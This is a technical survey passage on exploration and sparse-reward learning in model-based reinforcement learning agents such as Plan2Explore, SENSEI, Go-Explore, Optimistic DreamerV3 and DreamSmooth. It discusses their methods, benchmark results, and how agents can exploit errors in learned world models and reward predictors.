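If the environment provides no reward, the agent can generate one for itself. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore that rewards itself for reaching situations its model cannot yet predict. Alongside the world model, it trains five small networks. Each takes the current model state and an action, and predicts the features that the encoder will extract from the next image. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

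$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar\mu\big)^2$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and $K = 5$. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they give different answers about unfamiliar situations. As data about a situation accumulate, their answers converge and the reward for going there shrinks. The measure comes from *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which used it to train a policy on experience from the environment.

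Plan2Explore adds the use of imagined trajectories to maximise disagreement. Its exploration policy trains on them with $D$ in place of the task's reward, then acts in the real environment to collect new data. The policy can therefore head for places it expects to be novel, whereas an agent that computes novelty only after arriving learns to return to places that used to be novel. Sekar and colleagues tested this difference with a variant that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience. On the eight tasks where they report both, the variant averaged 227 points and Plan2Explore averaged 637.

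In these tests, the agent explored simulated robot tasks for 3.5 million steps without any reward. The researchers then used a reward function to label the recorded experience and trained a new policy in imagination, without further contact with the environment. With a sparse reward, this works only if the agent has already visited states that earn the reward while exploring.

| Task | Random actions | Curiosity | Plan2Explore | Dreamer, with rewards throughout |
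|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum Swingup | 17 | 57 | 793 | 829 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 95 | 325 | 603 | 790 |
| Hopper Hop | 12 | 390 | 433 | 337 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 464 | 290 | 271 | 436 |
| Quadruped Walk | 130 | 368 | 183 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 342 | 489 | 564 | 695 |

The curiosity agent earns its intrinsic reward from the model's prediction errors instead of from disagreement. Although Plan2Explore explored without knowing the goal, it comes close to Dreamer on the pendulum and beats Dreamer at hopping. On Finger Turn Hard, random actions collected better data than any directed method. Quadruped Walk went badly, perhaps because a four-legged robot can move in many new ways that have little to do with walking.

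Broad exploration also produced a model that was useful for more tasks. When Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer only to make a simulated cheetah run forward, the data it collected were of little use for running backward or flipping in either direction. The data Plan2Explore collected supported all four tasks.

### When novelty distracts

A standard objection to novelty rewards is that an agent can get stuck watching noise. If a screen turns black or white at random, an agent rewarded for prediction errors would keep watching it, because no model can predict the next colour. Disagreement avoids this problem in principle, because it measures what the agent could still learn and excludes unavoidable randomness. Each network in Plan2Explore minimises its squared error, so with enough data they all predict the same mid-grey and the variance between their predictions falls to zero.

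Sekar and colleagues describe disagreement as an approximation to the expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true model.

That reply does not cover things that are learnable but pointless. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) ran Plan2Explore on Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer. The agent spent most of its time stretching its arm, which produced new images and occasionally knocked a block off the table or closed a cabinet, whereas a person would have started with the objects.

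SENSEI borrows that human preference from a vision-language model, an AI system trained on both images and text. The procedure is:

1. Plan2Explore explores for 500,000 steps in the MiniHack dungeon game, or for a million in Robodesk.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of recorded images and picks the more interesting one of each pair.
3. A small network learns from these choices to give any image an interest score.
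4. During a new run, the world model learns to predict this score from its own internal state, so the agent can evaluate imagined situations without calling GPT-4.

The exploration reward adds the predicted interest $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$ to the disagreement $r^{\text{dis}}$, with weights that depend on the situation:

$$r^{\text{expl}} = \alpha\, \hat r^{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r^{\text{dis}}$$

In one MiniHack task, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in ordinary states, so the agent looks for interesting states. In states that rank in the top 10 per cent for interest, the weights change to $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, and the agent tries new things there.

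Both the interest and disagreement terms matter. One MiniHack task requires the agent to find a key, carry it to a chest and open the chest. An agent with the interest reward alone often reached the chest with the key but then hovered there, because standing next to a chest with a key scored highly and opening the chest would have ended the episode. With disagreement included, SENSEI opened the chest much more often. Neither SENSEI nor Plan2Explore knew the task's reward, but SENSEI reached the goal more often in both MiniHack tasks. DreamerV3 then learned the tasks faster starting from SENSEI's world model than from Plan2Explore's or from scratch.

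SENSEI depends on human hints. The MiniHack prompt describes finding items and exploring new rooms as crucial, and the standard Robodesk prompt lists what counts as interesting. Robodesk also used a hand-written rule to select informative image pairs. Some of these hints may be unnecessary, because when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk from one image, the resulting agent touched the objects about as often as with the standard prompt. GPT-4's labels are also noisy. When it judged the same Robodesk pairs from two camera angles, its answers matched for only 70 per cent of them, and a hand-written judge of interest led to more object interactions than GPT-4 did. The cost is modest, at $0.002 to $0.004 per comparison, or roughly $200 for the 100,000 comparisons in a MiniHack task.

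Recorded human play is a more direct way to use human knowledge. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 in imagination on a fixed dataset of people playing Minecraft, without letting it interact with the game. The agent did not have to explore to find rewards, because the human players had already found them. Recorded play does not help with a task that nobody has recorded.

### Weighing information against reward

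Plan2Explore first explores using only a novelty reward, then switches entirely to the task's reward. An agent that never returns to exploration cannot make up for anything it missed in the first phase. An alternative is to add the two rewards together, but this requires choosing their weights, and weights that work well for one task may work poorly for another.

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, adjust the weight automatically. Their bonus for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is an upper bound on the information gain:

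$$I(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{d+1} \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

An ensemble of models predicts the reward and the $d$ numbers that describe the next state. The ensemble's disagreement about quantity $j$ is $\sigma_j^2$, and the variance of the environment's noise is $\sigma^2$. Because the ensemble predicts the reward too, uncertainty about an action's reward is also a reason to try it. Plan2Explore's ensemble, by contrast, predicts only image features.

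MaxInfoRL sets the weight by comparing the current policy with a slow-moving copy of that policy. The weight on the bonus rises if the current policy is expected to gather less information than the copy, and falls if it is expected to gather more. This addresses a second common objection to bonuses, that they fade before the agent has explored enough. One rival method in the experiments also tuned its weight automatically, under a constraint that protects the task's reward, but its weight quickly fell to zero and it then pursued only the rewards it had already found.

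Sukhija and colleagues made exploration harder by penalizing large actions in tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Random exploration then incurs a penalty at every step before the agent has found the reward for success, so agents tend to learn to do nothing. The standard algorithm SAC, which explores by random variation, performed poorly with these penalties, especially in two of the three tasks. MaxInfoRL did best overall and solved the ordinary pendulum task within about 10,000 steps. The methods that explored first and switched to the task later did better than the rival with the vanishing weight, but only after the researchers tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand.

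MaxInfoRL trains its policy on real experience and uses its models only to compute the bonus. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that plan or train inside a learned model. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the task's reward and the model's uncertainty. Under certain assumptions about the smoothness of the environment, *SOMBRL* proves that regret grows more slowly than the amount of experience, so average regret shrinks towards zero.

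The method also worked on a real radio-controlled car, learning in 20 episodes to drift into a parking position for a sparse reward. A strong model-based method with less directed exploration got stuck on a worse solution.

### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) achieved the most striking results on the Atari games, without a learned world model. Before it, the best agents with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* attributes their limits to two problems it calls detachment and derailment.

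Detachment results from fading bonuses. Suppose an agent between two unexplored corridors explores part of the left one, uses up the bonuses there, and then wanders into the right one. When it has finished with the right corridor, the start of the left one is no longer novel, so the agent has no incentive to return to where it stopped. Derailment is a failure to get back to a promising place. If the route takes a hundred precise moves, an agent that adds random actions to explore will probably go wrong before it arrives.

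Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of the places it has reached:

1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for those it has visited less.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there by taking random actions, and adds any new places to the archive.

After finding good trajectories in this way, Go-Explore trains a neural network to reproduce them under less predictable conditions. Without knowledge of the games, it averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. With some easily supplied knowledge, it averaged 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge and 59,494 on Pitfall. None of DreamerV3, MuZero and PPO scored above zero on Pitfall.

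These scores depend on strong assumptions. The original method returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the game emulator, which a robot cannot do, nor can an agent in most real settings. Go-Explore also needs a rule for which images count as the same place. It shrinks them to a few coarse pixels or, in the version with game knowledge, uses facts such as the character's position and room. It also used far more than 200 million frames, so its scores are not directly comparable with DreamerV3's.

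*First return, then explore* (2020) addresses the main assumption with a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy to return to archived places. The agent learned to return to a room's entrance faster by sacrificing a life. Because a bug in the Atari software prevented an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level, the researchers ended each of its episodes at the first death. They also fixed a bug that turned scores above a million into a large penalty. Go-Explore then beat the human record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge.

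DreamerV3 already starts its imagined trajectories from recorded states, so in imagination it can return to any of them without retracing its steps. But the agent cannot learn what is in the next room by imagining a search from the last one it knows. It still has to walk there in the real game.

World models can, however, train the policy that takes the agent to a chosen state. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) builds on LEXA, an agent with two policies trained in imagination. One learns to reach a given goal in as few actions as possible, and the other seeks disagreement, as Plan2Explore does. LEXA picked its goals at random, whereas the newer method uses the world model to choose goals from which it expects exploration to be most productive. The first policy heads for the goal and the second then explores from there, so no emulator has to restore a saved state. SENSEI's switch between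 finding an interesting state and trying new things there follows the same principle.

### Optimistic World Models

Novelty bonuses change what the agent wants and leave its model alone. Optimistic World Models instead bias the model towards better outcomes. The idea dates back to 1982, when Kumar and Becker proposed choosing the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\, J^{\text{best}}(p) + \frac{F_t(p)}{t}$$

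$J^{\text{best}}(p)$ is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve if model $p$ were true, so the first term favours models that allow high reward, and $\alpha(t)$ sets how strongly. $F_t(p)$ is the log-likelihood of the $t$ transitions observed so far, so the second term measures how well the model fits the data.

In the slot machine example, suppose the agent has made 1,000 plays, only two of them on the blue machine. Changing its estimate for blue from 0 to 60 per cent would worsen the second term by about 0.002. Raising its estimate for red from 50 to 60 per cent would worsen it by about 0.02, because the agent has much more evidence about red. The preference for high rewards therefore has most effect where the agent has little evidence. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.02, the agent prefers the optimistic model of blue and tries that machine. Kumar and Becker proved that the agent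 converges to an optimal policy, in a long-run average sense, provided that $\alpha(t)$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/t$.

Mete and colleagues turn this into an extra loss for DreamerV3's world model, computed on imagined trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(z_{\ell+1} \mid h_{\ell+1}) - \eta_m \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{H}\big[p(z_{\ell+1} \mid h_{\ell+1})\big]$$

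$A_\ell$ is the advantage, the same scaled difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate that trains the actor. Here it raises the probability of predicted next codes $z_{\ell+1}$ that have good outcomes, rather than the probability of actions. If the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that a door will open, and imagined trajectories in which it opens go better than expected, the loss raises that probability a little. The actor is then more likely to try the door, and if it does, the real result goes into the replay buffer. The second term keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain. Training on one Atari game took 138 minutes, compared with 115 for plain DreamerV3.

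The main result is on Atari100k, a benchmark that gives agents only 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.7 per cent and DreamerV3 97.5 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and the human reference is 100 per cent.

Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points of this gain. Without them, the averages would be 72 and 70 per cent. Mete and colleagues class Up N Down as a game with frequent rewards, and the median score in Krull fell.

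The results on sparse rewards are less dramatic:

| Task | DreamerV3, mean (median) | Optimistic DreamerV3, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye, 400,000 frames | 894 (100) | 1,676 (100) |
| Freeway, 400,000 frames | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, from images | 14 (0) | 39 (36) |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, from images | 752 (757) | 796 (791) |

The mean score on Private Eye almost doubled but the median did not change, so the improvement came from a minority of high scores. The acrobot now gets some reward in a typical run, but is still far from the maximum of 1,000. In longer runs of 40 million samples, Optimistic DreamerV3 reached nearly twice DreamerV3's average on Private Eye. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with fewer samples.

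This is probably because the first sum in the loss disappears when every predicted reward is zero, since every advantage is then zero too. This kind of optimism can amplify a reward that the agent has glimpsed, but it can't guide the agent towards one that is absent from the data. R-MAX's optimism doesn't require the reward to be in the data, but it relies on a small table, where the agent can list what it has not tried.

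Biasing the model is also risky because the actor trains on the model's predictions. In *Towards tractable optimism in model-based reinforcement learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2021) explain that any optimistic method must overestimate values, but not so much that the estimates become inaccurate. Mete and colleagues set $\alpha$ to just 0.0001. At 0.1, performance on a sparse version of the cartpole task was poor. They also kept $\alpha$ constant in their main experiments, although the theory requires it to shrink, and they suggest that adapting it during training would work better. SOMBRL avoids biasing the model by adding its optimism to the reward, but it has to train an ensemble to measure uncertainty.

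### Exploring unfamiliar games with few actions

*OPINE-World* (2026) tests exploration on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an agent has to work out without instructions. Its agent represents its world model as a program and uses Bayesian estimates to decide what to investigate. With 400 actions per game, the agent cleared 141 of 183 levels. It cleared 115 without the Bayesian guidance, and 106 when it sometimes headed for a random object instead. On a score that also rewards short solutions, the three versions got 66, 53 and 39 points.

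When actions are this scarce, an agent can easily mistake a new model's errors for discoveries. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) corrects for this in an agent that keeps a graph of the states it has reached and the actions it has tried in each. A world model scores the available actions by novelty, and the agent subtracts a correction so that the errors of a still inaccurate model do not count as novelty. Until the agent has recorded five prediction errors, it ignores the scores and chooses actions at random.

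## Predicting rewards that almost never occur

After the agent has reached the reward a few times, through luck or directed exploration, the replay buffer holds those steps. But the actor trains on predicted rewards, so it learns little from them until the reward predictor outputs a reward in the right states. The predictor can miss the real reward or predict rewards where there are none. When rewards are rare, neither mistake changes its average loss much.

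### Why predicting zero works so well

Take a buffer in which one step in 10,000 gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. A predictor that always outputs zero is right 99.99 per cent of the time, and its mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}(1-0)^2 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}(0-0)^2 = 0.0001$$

Learning the reward perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.0001, and the predictor gets few chances to learn it. A DreamerV3 batch holds 1,024 steps, so with uniform sampling about nine in ten batches contain no reward. DreamerV3 instead predicts a distribution and uses a cross-entropy loss, but the problem is much the same, because a predictor that gives the reward a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every state has an average loss of about 0.001.

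Sparse rewards are even harder to predict when their timing is uncertain. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2024) point out in *DreamSmooth* that a predictor that outputs a reward of 1 one step early makes an error at both steps, for a total squared error of 2, while predicting zero throughout gives a total of only 1. They suspect that this is why predictors omit sparse rewards.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a predictor can also spread its prediction over several steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to come at any of five steps, predicting 0.2 at each gives an expected squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting zero, and gets the total right. But this reduces an already tiny loss by only a fifth, so training may take a long time to find it. With absolute error, spreading the prediction gives an expected error of 1.6, still compared with 1 for predicting zero, so zero is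 the best guess. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that reward prediction stayed difficult with every loss function they compared, and that absolute error made the agent much worse.

The images often don't show exactly when a reward occurs. In Lee and colleagues' version of Robodesk, the arm earns a large reward when a block first touches a bin, but the camera doesn't show the contact. DreamerV3 also missed most of the rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft that Lee and colleagues describe as deterministic and fully observable. However, Crafter rewards each of its 22 achievements only the first time, so predicting its rewards requires information about what the agent has already done.

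*CompilerDream* (2024) reports the same failure in a world model trained to choose the optimisation steps a compiler applies to a program. Most steps leave the number of instructions unchanged and earn no reward, and the reward predictor often defaulted to zero.

One remedy is to show the predictor more rewarded steps. When Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those containing a sparse reward, DreamerV3 improved on Robodesk but still learned more slowly than with their own method, so data imbalance is only part of the problem. A larger reward predictor made almost no difference. Bierling (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, replaces uniform sampling with prioritised replay, adds an exploration bonus, and reports faster learning, particularly with sparse rewards. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) gives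 episodes with rare outcomes more weight in the loss. Dreamer 4 also samples rewarded sequences more often.

### Spreading a reward over time

DreamSmooth changes the target instead. When an episode ends, it replaces each reward $r_t$ with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps the average extends in each direction. The weights $f_i$ can follow a bell curve (Gaussian smoothing), be equal (uniform smoothing), or cover only past rewards and shrink with age (an exponential moving average). The smoothed rewards go into the replay buffer, and the agent never trains on the originals.

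The Gaussian that Lee and colleagues used, which has a width of three steps, turns a reward of 1 into a low hump that peaks at 0.13 and has about three quarters of its total within three steps of the original reward. Predicting this hump one step early gives a squared error of 0.005, while predicting zero gives 0.094. Smoothing therefore reduces the error of the early prediction from twice that of predicting zero to about one eighteenth of it.

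Blur in the timing of a predicted reward has little effect on the actor. At DreamerV3's discount factor, moving a reward by three steps changes the return by less than 1 per cent, and an action that leads to the reward still has a higher predicted return than one that doesn't.

Lee and colleagues tested reward smoothing on Robodesk, on a robot hand that must turn a block to a series of orientations, and on a wheel loader that dumps rocks into a truck. Without smoothing, DreamerV3 got stuck after the first Robodesk task and often dropped rocks outside the truck. Gaussian and uniform smoothing both clearly improved its learning speed and final performance in all three environments. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents on the robot hand task, although one needed a buffer already filled with good episodes. It made little difference on common benchmarks where rewards are easy to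 predict.

These tasks are moderately long, at 300 to 500 decisions per episode, and give frequent small rewards for progress. The experiments therefore show that smoothing helps an agent detect a large, rare bonus on top of other rewards, which is easier than learning from the rare reward alone. *SLOPE* (2026) tests the harder case by comparing its own method with smoothing on robot-arm tasks that have only sparse rewards. It finds that smoothing brought no significant gain over the unsmoothed baseline. Smoothing doesn't help an agent find a reward, because it only spreads rewards the agent has already found.

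### When smoothing does harm

In Crafter, Gaussian smoothing improved the predictions for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached, but the agent scored lower than plain DreamerV3. The measure of prediction counted only hits, and the smoothed predictor also produced many false alarms. When Lee and colleagues varied the direction of the smoothing, spreading each reward only onto later steps worked best, followed by spreading it both ways, then only onto earlier steps.

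Spreading a reward onto earlier steps gives the agent part of it before it does what the reward is for. For a state where the agent is standing next to a tree, the reward predictor can learn only how often past policies went on to collect the wood. In imagination, the agent can receive this early reward and then walk away without collecting the wood.

Lee and colleagues prove that if smoothing uses only past rewards and the state includes the full history, the best policy under the smoothed rewards is also best under the original ones. They have no such guarantee for Gaussian smoothing, which makes the reward at a step depend on what the policy does next. They argue that the best policy should still be the same, since smoothing preserves each episode's total reward. However, that argument applies to the recorded rewards, whereas the actor trains on predicted ones.

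Even the recorded total can change near the end of an episode, because the method repeats the last reward to fill in the missing steps after it. With a Gaussian of width three, a reward on the final step counts about 1.75 times, and one on the step before it about 0.7 times. This could matter in tasks that end on success.

Smoothing also moves a reward by only a few steps, so connecting a reward to a cause hundreds of steps earlier requires methods that redistribute delayed rewards.

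### Rewards that exist only in imagination

Suppose the predictor outputs 0.01 in a region where the true reward is zero. If the region makes up 1 per cent of the buffer, this adds one millionth to the mean squared error. But with a discount factor of 0.997, the predicted return for staying there forever is $0.01/(1-0.997) \approx 3.3$, more than three times the return from a single real reward of 1. The actor is trained to maximize predicted returns, so it tends to find such errors.

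The world model can also create a false reward by imagining a success that would not have happened, even if the reward predictor is right about the imagined state. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on how errors in dynamics and rewards affect returns, and the bound is tighter when the reward changes gradually from state to state. A sparse reward can instead jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical states, so a small error in the state can produce a large error in the reward.

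*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether an agent can avoid such errors altogether. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return. In other words, the model prefers the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, any wrong reward function has such a pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. (A predictor that always outputs zero is safe in this sense, because it prefers nothing.) The 2026 paper extends the result to wrong dynamics. The theorem doesn't say how much return the agent would lose, or whether training would find the bad policy.

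*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that DreamerV3's imagined rewards reached about 50 times the real ones in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. This is weak evidence, and the headline figure for the proposed remedies is a model's prediction that has not yet been checked by measurement.

Better evidence comes from robots that practise in video world models. *DreamTrue* (2026) played out the actions of several policies in world models and in a simulator. People judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded, so the comparison did not depend on a reward predictor. The baseline models often showed the task completed when the grasp had failed in the simulator. According to a line fitted to their results, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7 per cent of the time. DreamTrue's own model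 cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, studied what happens when a policy trains on such successes. A classifier gave a reward whenever the imagined image looked like a finished task. Success in imagination kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. Updating the world model on data from the newer policy narrowed the gap, because the model needed data about what that policy does. With 2,500 trajectories from the original policy, the final success rate on two groups of simulated tasks was 77.5 per cent. When 1,000 of those trajectories came from the improved policy instead, it was 82.5 per cent. DreamerV3 collects data from its current policy throughout training, which should correct many false rewards, but an agent that learns offline can't collect new data.

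Whether predicting false rewards or missing real ones is worse probably depends on the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found false rewards more harmful in Montezuma's Revenge. However, its agent also had a novelty bonus, so it could still make progress when rewards were missing, and the false rewards came from simulated reward models that were not part of a world model.

Designers have tried several ways to make false rewards less attractive:

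- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, multiply each imagined reward by $1 - \alpha H$, where $H$ is a learned score for how unreliable the imagined video is. This gave an average success rate of 63.7 per cent, against 60.9 for a version of WoVR with a fixed world model. The best $\alpha$ varied between groups of tasks. If it is too small, false successes still mislead the policy, and if it is too large, the agent throws away useful experience.
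- *Dream to Remember* (2026) stops an imagined trajectory at a predicted success, so a false success can't keep paying. For one world model that was too inaccurate to train a policy in, it used no reward model at all.
- *Perception into Imagination* (2026) also trains the reward predictor on imagined states. It replays recorded actions in the world model without showing it further observations, so the predictor sees the kind of states it will have to judge.

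### DreamerV3's safeguards

DreamerV3 initializes the output weights of its reward predictor and critic to zero. This matters because the reward predictor assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values from about −485 million to +485 million and predicts their weighted average. With zero weights, every value gets the same probability and the average is exactly zero. If the highest value's probability were just 0.000001 greater than the lowest's, the prediction would shift by 485. Starting at zero removes these accidental rewards, but it doesn't prevent false ones from developing later.

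The second safeguard, the critic's extra loss on real replayed rewards, gives only partial protection when the predictor misses a reward. Imagined targets, which include the predictor's zero for the missed reward, have more than three times the weight of replayed ones. At the step just before the reward, the λ-return places only 5 per cent of its weight on the critic's estimate for the rewarded state, unless the imagined trajectory ends there.

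Lee and colleagues tested an earlier version of DreamerV3, whose critic learned only from predicted rewards. Smoothing may therefore help the current version less than it helped the earlier one.

### Learning the model from dense rewards

Designers can often write a dense reward for training, but an agent may learn to maximise that reward at the expense of the real task. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) therefore use dense rewards only to train a world model. They train a DreamerV3-style teacher in a driving simulator, with rewards for progress, speed and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions. They then freeze it and train a student whose only reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps.

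The student learns its own world model, actor and critic. The teacher's and student's world models both process the student's experience, and an extra loss pulls the student's internal states and its predictions of the next ones towards the teacher's. This is a form of distillation (training one network to match another). The student doesn't copy the teacher's actions, values or rewards.

Khanzada and Kwon compare this with hindsight relabelling, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. If a car was heading for a junction but ended up at a lay-by, the method stores a copy of the trajectory with the lay-by as its goal and a reward for arriving. They add four such copies of each trajectory, with goals that the car reached within the next five steps. The reward predictor then has many more successes to learn from. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged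 over three runs.

| Agent | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with dense rewards | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse rewards only | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse, with relabelling | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Sparse, with distillation | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |
| Sparse, with both | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

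Relabelling worked nearly as well as distillation for lane following on new routes, and it needed no teacher. It failed at overtaking, perhaps because reaching a nearby point teaches the agent little about getting past another car and back into lane. Combining the two methods failed everywhere. Khanzada and Kwon suspect that the relabelled data clash with the teacher's model, but they did not test this.

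On new routes, the student overtakes successfully about 27 times as often as the teacher, but it still fails 94 per cent of the time and collides about 27 times per kilometre. The success figures for overtaking also call for some caution, because the teacher had a 95 per cent success rate on the training routes but completed an overtake in only 71 per cent of episodes.

It is also unclear why distillation works. The student still has to reach its first success by itself, and the plain sparse agent never did so in overtaking. Perhaps training with dense rewards led the teacher's model to represent what matters for driving, such as the car's position in its lane, which would make success easier to predict. Or perhaps the teacher drove further and saw more of the road. Distilling a student from a model trained on the teacher's driving, but without the dense rewards, would help separate these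 explanations.

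## Carrying the value of a distant reward back to the present

Even a perfect reward predictor, which outputs 1 in the state that earns the reward and 0 everywhere else, gives the agent no guidance 1,000 steps earlier, because a trajectory imagined from there ends long before the reward. The actor can therefore compare early actions only by the critic's value estimates. The critic has to learn these estimates backwards, starting with the states near the reward. As the value is carried back, discounting shrinks it and the critic's errors build up.

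### How far one update reaches

With DreamerV3's settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, $\lambda = 0.95$, $H = 15$), the target for the first state of an imagined trajectory takes in at most 15 steps. On average it takes in fewer, because the λ-return mixes in shorter versions. The versions that look at least $n$ steps ahead have a total weight of $\lambda^{n-1}$, so the average reach is

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{14} = \frac{1-\lambda^{15}}{1-\lambda} \approx 10.7 \text{ steps}$$

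States further along the trajectory have fewer steps left, and the average over all fifteen of them is only 6.4.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies 1,000 steps ahead and the critic starts at zero everywhere. The first update gives value to states within 15 steps of the reward, the second to states within 30, and so on. The backup depth, the number of successive updates before any value reaches the starting state, is therefore at least 67. The value is negligible at that point because the 15-step return has only 49 per cent of the weight in each update. Half of the value arrives after about 93 updates and nearly all of it after about 105. These figures assume that every update covers every state on the route and that the critic fits each target exactly.

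A hundred updates are a small fraction of a Minecraft run, which has about three million. But each update draws only 1,024 of up to five million recorded steps, and a given step is drawn about 32 times before the buffer overwrites it. If the critic had to learn about each state separately, imagined targets would carry the value back only about $32 \times 15 = 480$ steps in that time.

The critic is a neural network, however, so an update for one state also changes its estimates for similar ones. If it learns in one cave that holding an iron pickaxe is valuable, its estimate for holding one elsewhere probably rises too, without the value having to pass back through every step in between. In Minecraft the critic has to generalise like this, because the game generates a new world for every episode. But it may also overvalue states that look similar and don't lead to reward.

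The limit of 15 steps applies only to imagined targets. When the critic trains on the real 64-step sequences in a batch, one update can carry value across up to 63 steps, although the average reach from the first state is about 19 steps.

### Where the entropy bonus takes over

Discounting shrinks a reward of 1 to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at a distance of about 2,700 steps. This is also the weight $\eta$ of the actor's entropy bonus. To see what this means, take a state with two actions, one of which leads to the reward for certain while the other rules it out. With a perfect critic and no other rewards, the actor's loss is lowest when

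$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(Q(a)/\eta\big)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected return after action $a$. If the reward is 1,000 steps away, the actor picks the right action practically every time. At 2,700 steps it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at 4,000 steps 50.5 per cent, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

The 2,700 steps are only a rough guide, because the actor responds to differences between actions, not to the size of a reward. A single action rarely decides whether the reward arrives. If the right action raises the chance of the reward by ten percentage points, the actor's preference for it already drops to 73 per cent at about 1,930 steps. The same happens if other rewards spread the returns over a range of 10, since DreamerV3 divides by that range. Errors in the critic can also hide the difference between actions at much shorter delays. But an early action that brings the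 distant reward closer may also earn nearer rewards.

Making the reward larger helps only a little. A reward 100 times as large extends the 2,700-step mark by only about 1,530 steps, and DreamerV3's scaling cancels that gain if returns of that size are common.

### Does simulating forward make this unnecessary?

*World Models*, a survey (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts imagination with methods that pass value backwards. According to the survey, an agent with a world model can simulate the consequences of its actions and evaluate long-term returns directly, so it does not rely on a sparse reward to propagate credit back through time.

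A reward inside the imagined trajectory enters the targets at once. For rewards beyond it, the Dreamer agents, which Zidan and colleagues use as their example, still depend on the critic. They pass value backwards as older agents do, but in jumps of up to 15 steps.

Imagined experience lets an agent carry the value of a distant reward back to earlier states while interacting much less with the environment. The agent can update its critic many times without acting, and from any recorded state it can compare actions that it never tried there.

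*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) shows the difference between predicting a state and valuing it, in tasks that often give a reward only at the end. Its world model predicts the next state for several candidate actions, and PPO's ordinary critic values each prediction. The comparisons help train the policy, and the average value gives the critic an extra one-step target. Even if the predictions are accurate, comparing them doesn't help when the critic has not yet learned which predicted state is closer to success.

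Another approach is to start imagined trajectories close to the reward. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, improve a pretrained robot policy with imagined trajectories of 50 environment steps. The only reward is a 1 whenever a classifier detects success in the imagined state, and trajectories that start early in a task may never reach success. Training therefore begins with trajectories that mostly start from recorded states near the end of the task, and gradually adds earlier starting states. This way, the critic learns the values of later states before it has to estimate the values of earlier ones.

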